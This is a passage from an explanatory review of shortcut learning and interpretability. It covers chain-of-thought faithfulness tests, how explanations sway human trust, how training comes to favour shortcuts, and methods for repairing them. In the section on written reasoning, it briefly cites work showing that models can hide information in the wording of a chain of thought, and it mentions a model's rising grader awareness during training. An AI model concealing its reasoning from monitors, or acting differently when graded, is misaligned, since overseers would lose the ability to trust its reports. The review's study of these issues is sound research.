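The model might ignore the change, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu call the last of these error propagation. They used the benchmarks GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles). The table shows how often errors propagated, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

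| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

On easy questions, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite the corrupted step, so the answer did not depend on that step. On hard questions, it often followed the corrupted text to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning matters more as a task becomes harder for the model.

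The comparison between benchmarks is not entirely fair, because the researchers changed numbers in GSM8K but inserted false statements in the other two. They therefore also inserted false statements into GSM8K, where errors propagated 6.5% of the time, and changed numbers in hard arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, where errors propagated 64.5% of the time. Difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of change. Within MMLU, where the format stays the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

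The 40.9% is probably too high, because the software sometimes marked correct BIG-Bench Hard answers as wrong. People checked a random sample and found that errors had propagated in 24% of cases for BIG-Bench Hard, 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K. The benchmarks rank in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

Jia and Mu tested no model with 70 billion parameters or more, so their percentages do not carry over to today's leading models. If the pattern depends on how hard a task is for the model, spoiled steps should not affect a stronger model's answers on any of the three benchmarks, and its answers should depend on its written reasoning only for much harder problems. That is a reasonable guess, but it may not hold for every model. The DeepSeek model, which had special training in reasoning, followed few errors even where its accuracy was low.

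The experiment also tests only whether the text affects the answer. An answer could depend heavily on a chain of thought that leaves out a hint. A spoiled step might also not change the answer because the model had already solved the problem internally, using the method its original text described.

### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning useless?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many researchers have read too much into hint tests. A chain of thought is a compressed report, so it can be incomplete without being false. A hint might lead a model to examine option C more closely, find a good argument for it, and write down only the argument. That argument could still have contributed to the answer. Mentioning the hint also proves little, since a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

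*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a more pessimistic view. It cites experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant text and still give accurate answers, so the words people read may not carry the meaning that the model uses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for this meaning inside five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer, while removing random ones barely changed it. But the chain of thought did not always express the important features.

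Calling an omission "incomplete" rather than "unfaithful" makes little difference to someone looking for a wrong reason. If a model relied on the hospital's metal token to make a diagnosis but described only the lungs, everything in its report might be true, and the reader would still not learn about the token.

A better defense of reading chains of thought is that hint tests use the wrong kind of case. To act on a hint, the model only has to copy a letter, which it can do without writing anything about the hint. But if a model cannot solve a problem, such as a long calculation, without writing down intermediate results, those results have to be in the text in some form. A false account is then harder to produce because the model has to use the text for the real one.

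Jia and Mu's results fit this argument, since the text influenced the answer more when the task was hard. Results from MonitorBench, a benchmark that Yeadon and colleagues cite, also fit, since a reader could more easily detect an influence that shaped the intermediate reasoning than one that mainly affected the final response.

The reply has limits. A person may be unable to read the text that a model needs, and Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide information in the wording of a chain of thought. More importantly, a shortcut such as recognising a hospital token or leaning towards "no" requires no intermediate results. Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence of how a model got through a long derivation than of whether it used a shortcut. A model may have used a shortcut even if its chain of thought doesn't mention one. When the chain of thought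 does mention a shortcut, it gives a tester a good lead to follow up by removing the cue.

### What a fluent explanation does to its reader

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust an AI model's answer, using visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. In the first study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or an occlusion heatmap. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their average confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. After the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8% and their confidence rose to 3.81.

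The second study had 100 students in five groups. The AI answered six of the ten puzzles correctly. Students who saw written explanations overcame the AI's mistakes in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for students who instead saw the probability the AI gave to each option. The paper's first version concluded that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors.

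The current version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, withdraws that conclusion because the differences in recovery were not statistically significant. The first version's evidence on recovery was already doubtful because it reported the same test statistic, 50.55, for recovery and overall accuracy. With 20 students in each group and four AI mistakes per student, the percentages represent 13 and 30 successes out of 80. A real difference is still possible, but the study cannot establish one.

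In both versions, explanations helped with a different task, in which eighty students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| What the students saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| The answer and an AI explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
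| The answer and the AI's probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone. One likely reason is that they could check a verbal argument directly against the question, whereas a reader has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes before checking it. The AI's probabilities were less useful here because it often gave very high ones to its wrong answers. But the two studies also used different models and explanations of different quality, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

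Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews the research and describes the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting. It adds that links to sources can reduce overreliance, although few people open them.

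*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared explanations with evidence. Participants checked AI-generated answers about a document, and some of the answers were wrong. They had either the whole document, a tool that found relevant passages, or an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the whole document and judged about as well. They were also quick with the explanation, but they trusted the AI too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long.

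## Tracing why training led the model to those features

Once tests have shown that a model relies on a shortcut, its developer may want to know how training produced that reliance. There are three kinds of cause to consider. The training data may contain a correlation between the shortcut and the right answer. Training lowers a penalty, called the objective, and using any feature that predicts the label can help lower it. The learning process may also strengthen some predictive features more than others.

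For the pneumonia network, the first two causes could be enough, because the hospital helped to predict the label and nothing in the penalty discouraged its use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls this a structural failure, because the model with the best possible test score would use the shortcut too. Its example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the picture.

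That explanation does not work when the relevant feature already determines the answer. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the hair in a photograph determines the label "blond", so a shortcut adds no information. Models trained on such tasks still use shortcuts, so the learning process may be the cause.

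### Two features that both predict perfectly

A classifier with two weights is enough to show how the learning process can favour a shortcut. Suppose every training example is either (1, 3) with the label +1 or (−1, −3) with the label −1. The first number is the relevant feature and the second is the shortcut. The classifier computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers +1 if the score is positive. The weights (10, 0) use only the relevant feature and give the positive examples a score of 10. The weights (0, 10/3) use only the shortcut and also give 10, as do the weights (1, 3). The penalty, log(1 + e^(−ys)), depends only on the label y and the score, so it is identical for all three. Neither the data nor the objective favours one of them.

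Gradient descent, the training rule from the first section, does. Each step changes the weights by

η · 1/(1 + e^(ys)) · (1, 3).

The negative examples push in the same direction as the positive ones because their inputs and labels both have the opposite sign. If the weights start at zero, every step adds a positive multiple of (1, 3), so they always have the form (c, 3c). The score for the example (1, 3) is then

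c · 1 + 3c · 3 = c + 9c = 10c,

and the shortcut supplies nine tenths of it. In the conflict case (1, −3), the relevant feature calls for +1, but the score is c − 9c = −8c. The classifier gets it wrong, and further training only makes the score more negative.

The shortcut's size affects the score twice, because its weight grows three times as fast and the classifier then multiplies that weight by a value three times as large. If the developer had measured the shortcut in units that made it 1 instead of 3, each feature would have supplied half the score.

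Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also changes the result. Adam, long the default for deep networks, rescales the steps for each weight separately. With Adam, both weights in this example would grow equally, and the shortcut would supply three quarters of the score. The model would still get the conflict case wrong, with a score of c − 3c = −2c.

Training also changes the model less as the score rises. The factor 1/(1 + e^(ys)) is 0.5 at the start and about 0.000045 once the score is 10, so after a shortcut has produced high scores, training does little to strengthen other features. Researchers call this gradient starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a related result for small networks, in which the gradients for a simple feature keep growing while those for a complex one fluctuate.

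A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when its training data include conflict cases, although only weights with w₁ greater than 3w₂ classify (1, −3) correctly. Puli and colleagues showed this by training a linear classifier on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number was a relevant feature that always matched the label, and another was a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. The classifier learned to label every training example correctly, but scored below 40% on new data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions. Puli and colleagues trace this to a known property of gradient descent. When perfect classification is possible, gradient descent moves towards the smallest weights that classify every example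 correctly by a set margin, and a large shortcut needs only a small weight.

### Simple features and available features

Features in real data differ in complexity as well as size. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce models that use the simplest feature available.

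To test for it, they joined pictures in pairs, a handwritten 0 with a car in one class and a handwritten 1 with a truck in the other. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs. Replacing the vehicle with a random one didn't change the networks' answers, so the answers depended entirely on the digit. The networks were able to use the vehicles, since one of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when given only the vehicles.

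The bias persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In an artificial dataset, the simple feature could give the right answer at most 95% of the time, while each of the more complex features could give it every time. Networks trained on all the features scored about 95% on new examples. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks of the same kind learned the complex ones and scored 100%, so the first networks had enough capacity and data to learn them too.

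In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that the word "simple" can conflate. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. They built datasets that varied each property independently, then compared how much a trained network relied on the shortcut with how much the best possible classifier would. In one test, the relevant feature was right 90% of the time, while the shortcut was right 85% of the time but was 64 times as large. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would, and deeper networks did so even more.

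The same thing happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. Making one shape larger made the network rely more on its colour, even when that colour was the less predictive of the two. This may partly explain why classifiers of waterbirds and landbirds use the background, which usually fills more of the photograph than the bird. When Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, or removed patches or colour from the background, accuracy rose on photographs where the bird and background pointed to different answers.

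Their linear models were almost unbiased, unlike the one in the (1, 3) example. This is probably because their features were imperfect. If no weights can classify every example correctly, the penalty has a single lowest point, and a linear model that trains for long enough reaches it whatever units the features are in. With two perfect features, infinitely many sets of weights are equally good, and the one the model ends up with depends on the path training takes.

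Later work has qualified the idea of simplicity bias. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found that image networks first use correlations between pairs of pixels and only later the information that encodes edges. Networks therefore start learning a shortcut sooner if it shows up in the simpler statistics. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in networks trained on the digits and vehicles, the strongest components do respond to the vehicles. A network may thus have learned a feature that its answers don't depend on, much as a probe can find information that later layers don't use.

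The cause of the bias is also in dispute. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites research that found simplicity bias in networks with random weights, which suggests that the bias comes from the network's design and not from training. A second paper called *Position*, on the study of training, suggests that the bias may instead be towards patterns that occur often in the data and happen to be simple. Frequency cannot explain Shah and colleagues' result, because their digits and vehicles were equally frequent, but it could explain many shortcuts in ordinary datasets.

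### Different amounts of data and different optimizers

More training data can make a network give up a shortcut, and it can also make a network take one up. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which will happen by treating learning as compression. With N training examples, the cost of a rule is

L + N · D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. The theory is that a network ends up with the cheapest rule.

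Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and requires 0.5 extra bits per example, while the relevant feature takes 1,100 bits and requires no extra bits per example. The relevant feature gives a shorter total description once there are more than 1,000/0.5, or 2,000, examples. If the shortcut required only 0.1 extra bits per example, that threshold would be 10,000 examples. If the shortcut predicted perfectly, its total description would stay shorter however much data of the same kind the developer collected.

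Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into those below and above 5. The digits' colours gave a simple but unreliable cue. With enough data, networks moved from colour to shape, as predicted. In another version, the pictures carried small watermarks that predicted the label better than shape but came in many patterns, so using them required a lot of memorisation. Networks relied on shape at first and moved to the watermarks as the data grew. Across all the versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The data were partly artificial, and the theory assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, whereas real networks shifted gradually and mixed them. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a bigger dataset will stop a network from using a shortcut. With more X-rays, for example, a network could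 start to rely on faint traces of the hospital, as these networks did with the watermarks.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, kept the data the same and changed the optimizer. They added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position identified the digit. When the pixel and the handwriting indicated different digits, a network trained with ordinary gradient descent mostly followed the handwriting, while one trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, mostly followed the pixel. The researchers' explanation is that gradient descent learns features one by one, strongest first, whereas Muon learns them all at about the same rate.

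Neither optimizer is safer in general. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel bright enough, it became the stronger feature, and Muon's network did better on digits without the pixel. DeepSeek-V4's developers used Muon, so the choice of optimizer matters for current language models. But this experiment used a small image network, so it can't show which shortcuts a language model would learn.

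### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now start with a model that someone else trained on a large dataset without labels for the task, then train a small classifier on its internal activity. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in models of this kind in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They used a version of LRP that shows which parts of two pictures make the model represent them as similar.

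PubMedCLIP, a medical model, represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text printed on the images. CLIP, the general model it derives from, matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. For pictures of fish, CLIP and two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people holding the fish. Classifiers built on these models were then tested after the suspected cue had been made uninformative.

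| Model | Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy on the changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP | COVID-19 | 88.6% | 75.2% (only films from the collection that included COVID-19) |
| CLIP | Trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% (logo on every picture) |
| Model trained with labels | Trucks | 83.8% | 83.2% (logo on every picture) |
| SimCLR | Fish | 82.2% | 78.6% (only pictures with people) |
| Barlow Twins | Fish | 83.1% | 75.6% (only pictures with people) |
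| Model trained with labels | Fish | 86.2% | 84.2% (only pictures with people) |

The model trained with labels also lost two points on the fish, so those pictures may simply be harder. That would explain about half of SimCLR's loss but less than half of Barlow Twins'.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these shortcuts come more from the learning method than from the data. CLIP learns by matching pictures to their captions, and text or a face in the picture often helps identify the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two altered crops of the same picture. A person in the middle of the picture appears in most crops, so the model can succeed without representing the fish.

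The explanation is plausible, but these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the method, because CLIP was also trained on different pictures. In the COVID-19 task, the data were an obvious cause as well. Every positive film came from one collection, while the NIH collection supplied only negatives. In the training set, 62% of the films from the first collection were positive, so a film's source would help any classifier predict its label. The classifier wrongly labelled as positive 40% of the test films without COVID-19 from the first collection.

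Their experiment on factory inspection separates the effects of method and data much better. A simple detector flagged a product as defective if its picture was far enough from pictures of good products. The detector was sensitive to fine pixel noise, and when the group switched to a smoother way of shrinking the pictures, the detector missed 26% of the defects instead of 4%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The fall ranged from 0.08 to 0.19 when the group used other distance formulas on the same pictures, so the formula affected how much the noise mattered.

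### Equally accurate runs that rely on different features

Sometimes neither the data nor the training method determines which features a model will use. In the (1, 3) example, if the weights start at (8, 0) instead of zero and training stops when the score reaches 10, they end at (8.2, 0.6). The conflict case then scores 8.2 − 1.8 = 6.4, which is correct. The classifier that started from zero ends at (1, 3) and gives the conflict case −8, which is wrong. Both classifiers have the same penalty and make no errors on an ordinary test set.

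D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. To check for this, they trained the same network repeatedly and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs only weakly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

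D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in how much models used a specific shortcut, the association between professions and gender. Starting from five separately pretrained copies of BERT, they trained 100 models to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. They then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these results and the actual share of women in each profession was only 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others.

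The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on ordinary test pictures, by an amount that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin disease classifier varied more than expected on only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03). Four tests would produce at least one result that strong by luck about 11% of the time.

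Comparing runs with different seeds can show whether a model's reliance on a shortcut was partly due to chance in training. If some runs rely on it and others don't, the data and the objective did not fully determine the outcome. If every run relies on it, the cause could still be the data, the objective or the training algorithm, since gradient descent from zero always produces the same weights in the (1, 3) example. The number of runs also limits what the comparison can find. If one run in 20 would avoid the shortcut, there is a 60% chance that none of ten runs will avoid it.

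Each seed requires a full training run, so developers of large models usually repeat only the later stages, which take less compute. This misses some of the variation. D'Amour and colleagues found that the pretraining seed also affected how much BERT relied on gender.

### Retraining on changed data

The most direct test of a suspected correlation is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model, and repeat the conflict test. If the model no longer relies on the feature, the correlation was necessary for that reliance. Zech and colleagues did something close to this by giving both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia, and Shah and colleagues did it by deleting the simple feature.

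The test assumes that the change to the training data affects only the suspected correlation. Deleting examples also leaves less data, so a developer should compare the result with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random. Each version should be trained several times, because changing the random seed alone can change how much a model relies on a shortcut. Accuracy is a poor measure of the outcome, because the model may come to rely on another shortcut, as Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier did.

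Varying the strength of a correlation takes more training runs but gives more information. Hermann and colleagues used photographs in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, the networks did better on photographs where it matched the bird and worse on those where it didn't. The best possible classifier would have changed much less. Comparing the networks with that classifier helps to separate the causes of their reliance on the background. The data and the objective explain as much reliance as the best classifier would show, and the learning process explains the rest. Researchers can make this comparison only when they know how the best classifier would behave, and they rarely know that outside data they have constructed.

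Researchers have also planted correlations in language models' training data. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested COCONUT, which trains a language model to do its intermediate reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. The researchers rearranged multiple-choice training questions so that C was correct 75% of the time. Accuracy on new questions fell only slightly, but the share of wrong answers that were C rose from about 30% to about 70%. The same habit would have produced some correct answers on questions where C was right, and nobody could have identified those from the accuracy score.

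*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) controlled how strongly irrelevant associations predicted facts in language models' training text. The models made confident, consistent errors that standard methods of detecting false statements missed. Larger models made them too, so size alone does not seem to protect a model from irrelevant associations in its training data.

These experiments show that a correlation can produce a shortcut in a language model, but not that it produced a particular shortcut in a model already in use. Showing that would require repeating the original training without the correlation, which is usually too expensive for the largest models. Testing copies saved at different stages of training is cheaper, but it shows only when the model changed, not why. For example, the rise in grader awareness during Claude Mythos 5's training does not show which training tasks were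 responsible.

### Estimating the influence of training examples

Instead of starting with a suspected correlation, a developer can start with one output and ask which training examples contributed to it. The obvious method is to leave out one example, retrain, and see how the output changes, but a dataset of 100,000 films would then need 100,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If n is the number of training examples, removing example z changes the penalty on a test case t by about

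(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The two ∇L terms are the gradients of the penalty for the test case and the training example. H is a table of how each parameter's gradient changes when any parameter changes. For the pneumonia network, it would have about 48 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the penalty is lowest and that removing one example would move the parameters only slightly. Deep networks often violate the first assumption, and so does the (1, 3) classifier. Larger weights always lower its penalty, so the penalty has no minimum, and H has no inverse.

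Another approach follows the training run and adds up how much each step on a given example changed the score for the test case. In the (1, 3) example, each step adds a multiple of (1, 3) to the weights. This changes the score for the conflict case (1, −3) by 1 − 9 = −8 times that multiple, so every training example counts as harmful. But if training averages the gradient over 1,000 such examples, each one has zero influence when measured by leaving it out, because the other 999 push the weights in exactly the same direction.

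Both results are correct, and the difference between them matters for tracing shortcuts. A model usually learns a shortcut from a great many examples, and would still learn it if any single one were removed. A list of the most influential individual examples can therefore miss the cause. Removing a whole group, such as every film with a certain token, is a better test.

People also have to recognise what the listed examples have in common and, as Adebayo and colleagues found, may need to start from an image that contains the shortcut. For language models, computing a gradient for every document considered takes additional compute.

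A developer can check a ranking of training examples by removing the examples at the top, retraining, and comparing the model's reliance on the shortcut with that of a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. If retraining takes too much compute, the developer can run the test on a smaller model, though that model may have learned a different shortcut.

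## Repairing the model or replacing it with one people can read

A developer who finds that a model relies on a shortcut can repair the model, replace it with one whose workings people can follow, or stop using it. A repair keeps most of what the network has learned, but nearly every repair method needs information about the shortcut that the developer may not have. A readable model is easier to check, though for some tasks nobody has built one that performs as well.

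### Reweighting the examples or retraining the last layer

The most obvious repair is to break the link between the shortcut and the answer in the training data, as Zech and colleagues did by giving both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia. When there are too few films for that, the developer can change how much each one counts. In the thousand X-rays example, the marker agreed with the diagnosis on 950 films and conflicted with it on 50. If those were training films, counting each conflicting film 19 times would give the two groups equal weight, and following the marker would be no better than guessing. But a large network could still memorise the 50 conflicting films and keep using the marker for everything else.

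Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, adjusts the weights during training. It sorts examples by their class and by whether they contain the shortcut, which usually gives four groups, and tries to make

max L(g)

as small as possible, where L(g) is the average penalty in group g and the maximum is over all the groups. In practice, a group's weight goes up while its penalty is high. The developer also has to keep the network's parameters small, because otherwise it can bring down the worst group's penalty by memorising the few films in it.

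Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. This takes little computing, but the smallest group limits the size of the set. DFR assumes that the network has learned the relevant feature along with the shortcut and that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. If the earlier layers never learned the relevant feature, retraining the last one can't supply it.

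### Penalising a region or an internal direction

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the training penalty itself. For each training example n, a person marks the parts that should not matter, setting A to 1 for those parts and 0 for the rest. Training then lowers the usual penalty plus

λ Σ (A(n,d) · ∂/∂x(n,d) Σ log p(n,k))².

The inner sum runs over the possible answers k, and the outer sum over examples n and their parts d. The added term is large when a small change to a marked part would change the network's outputs, and λ sets the term's weight.

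They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so every 3 had a shade of 180. In the test pictures, the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. The same design scored 96% on digits without squares, and marking the squares as irrelevant raised the test score to that level.

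The developer can't choose λ by the best score on held-out data if those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the two parts of the penalty are about equal. The method also requires a shortcut that someone can point to, such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. It doesn't suit a difference in contrast across the whole film.

*Finding and removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2022) introduced Class Artifact Compensation, in which the developer looks for the shortcut in the network's internal activity instead. The developer collects examples with and without the shortcut and estimates the direction v along which the activity they produce differs. The examples should all come from one class. If classes are mixed and most films with the token show pneumonia, v will partly represent pneumonia.

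One version of the method, P-ClArC, then inserts a step into the network that replaces the activity h with

h − v(v · (h − z)),

where v has length 1 and z is the average activity of the examples without the shortcut. Every film then has the same activity along v, so the later layers cannot use differences in that direction. Another version, RR-ClArC, leaves the activity alone and retrains the network with a penalty on how sensitive its output is to changes along v. Both need examples labelled for the shortcut, unlike SHIFT, which relied on a person's judgement of what each internal feature meant.

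### Generating the missing conflict cases

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) makes new conflict cases. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the procedure:

1. An image generator makes small, realistic changes to a picture until the network changes its answer.
2. A teacher who knows the subject decides whether the correct answer has changed too.
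3. If it hasn't, the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the network on the enlarged collection.

In one test, a network classified faces as smiling or serious, and a watermark in the corner was usually bolder on the smiling ones. The generator could change the network's output to "smiling" by darkening the watermark on a serious face. The teacher would see that the person still wasn't smiling and label the picture as serious. This produced an example of a serious face with a bold watermark, which the original collection had very few of.

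CFKD doesn't require the developer to know the shortcut in advance, and it can work even when the training data contain no conflict cases. But it depends heavily on the teacher and the generator. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher's verdicts with random ones, the network did no better than chance. On images of tissue that might contain breast cancer, CFKD raised the average accuracy across the four groups from 55.3% to 78.7%. With three other generators, the average was between 48.4% and 55.3%.

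### Comparing the repairs when conflict cases are scarce

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five of these methods on small image collections. All but one had 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures for choosing settings. In the "symmetric" versions, the shortcut matched the answer in 98% of each class, which left two rare groups with 8 training and 2 validation pictures each. The "asymmetric" versions had one such group.

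The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst group, in per cent. The methods that needed labels for the shortcut had correct ones.

| Task and shortcut | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness (symmetric) | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| The same (asymmetric) | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
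| Smiling; watermark (symmetric) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| The same (asymmetric) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond hair; gender (symmetric) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| The same (asymmetric) | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast (symmetric) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| The same (asymmetric) | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
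| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Most repairs helped, but few produced a network reliable enough to use with patients. DFR lowered worst-group accuracy on symmetric hair colour, as did Group DRO on symmetric smiling and CFKD on asymmetric tissue. Averaged over the nine rows, worst-group accuracy was 22% before repair, 36% with DFR, 48% with Group DRO and with P-ClArC, 61% with RR-ClArC and 63% with CFKD.

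CFKD's small lead deserves some suspicion. Both authors had helped to develop the method, and its average group accuracies on five of the collections are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so the study is not independent confirmation. The teacher was another network trained on balanced data for the same task, and a hospital that had such a network could use it directly. Without one, a pathologist would have to judge the generated pictures. The experiment produced four for every picture in the training and validation sets, or about 4,000 per collection.

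DFR was at a disadvantage because its developers recommend retraining on data the network hasn't seen, and Delzer and Bender had none to spare, so they reused training pictures. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the penalty was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. DFR did best on the follicles, where it had 93 pictures per group and the network still got some of them wrong.

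A good repair is hard to recognise when a rare group has only two validation pictures. A badly repaired network that is right on just 20% of that group still has a 4% chance of getting both pictures right. If a developer tries 100 settings that all produce networks this bad, and their errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Real settings produce related errors, so the danger is smaller than that, but Delzer and Bender did see it happen with P-ClArC on asymmetric hair colour. Making the correction near the network's input looked best on the validation pictures, but correcting a middle layer worked better on the larger test set.

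They also tried replacing the correct labels with labels from SpRAy, the method that groups similar heatmaps. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine collections, and a person usually had to draw the groups by hand for those five. On symmetric smiling, one group that should have contained only rare cases was 80% mislabelled, and RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6% to 12.6%. So the methods that need labels work best for a shortcut that someone has already identified and can recognise in individual pictures.

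### Retesting after a repair

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another, as happened with Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier. The collections in the 2026 study also contained additional shortcuts. For example, every tissue image with a black bar across it showed healthy tissue, and balancing the hospitals would not necessarily have removed that clue. After a repair, a developer should therefore repeat every conflict test on the original list, including those the network passed before, and then use attribution to look for new possible shortcuts.

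A heatmap can improve even though the network still relies on the wrong feature. The penalty that Ross and colleagues used measures the effect of tiny changes to the training examples. Suppose a marker's brightness is 0 when it is absent and 1 when it is present, and the network outputs 0.1 for any brightness below 0.4 and 0.9 for any above 0.6. A tiny change at 0 or 1 has no effect, so the penalty is zero and a gradient heatmap shows nothing at the marker, but adding the marker still raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9. Adding it to films of healthy patients and removing it from films of sick patients would reveal this. A better heatmap isn't evidence that a repair succeeded if the repair worked by improving the heatmap.

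Other repairs remove useful information along with the shortcut. Suppose a lesion produces the internal activity (1, 0), and the estimated direction of the marker is v = (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the lesion's. With z at zero, P-ClArC turns the lesion's activity into

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

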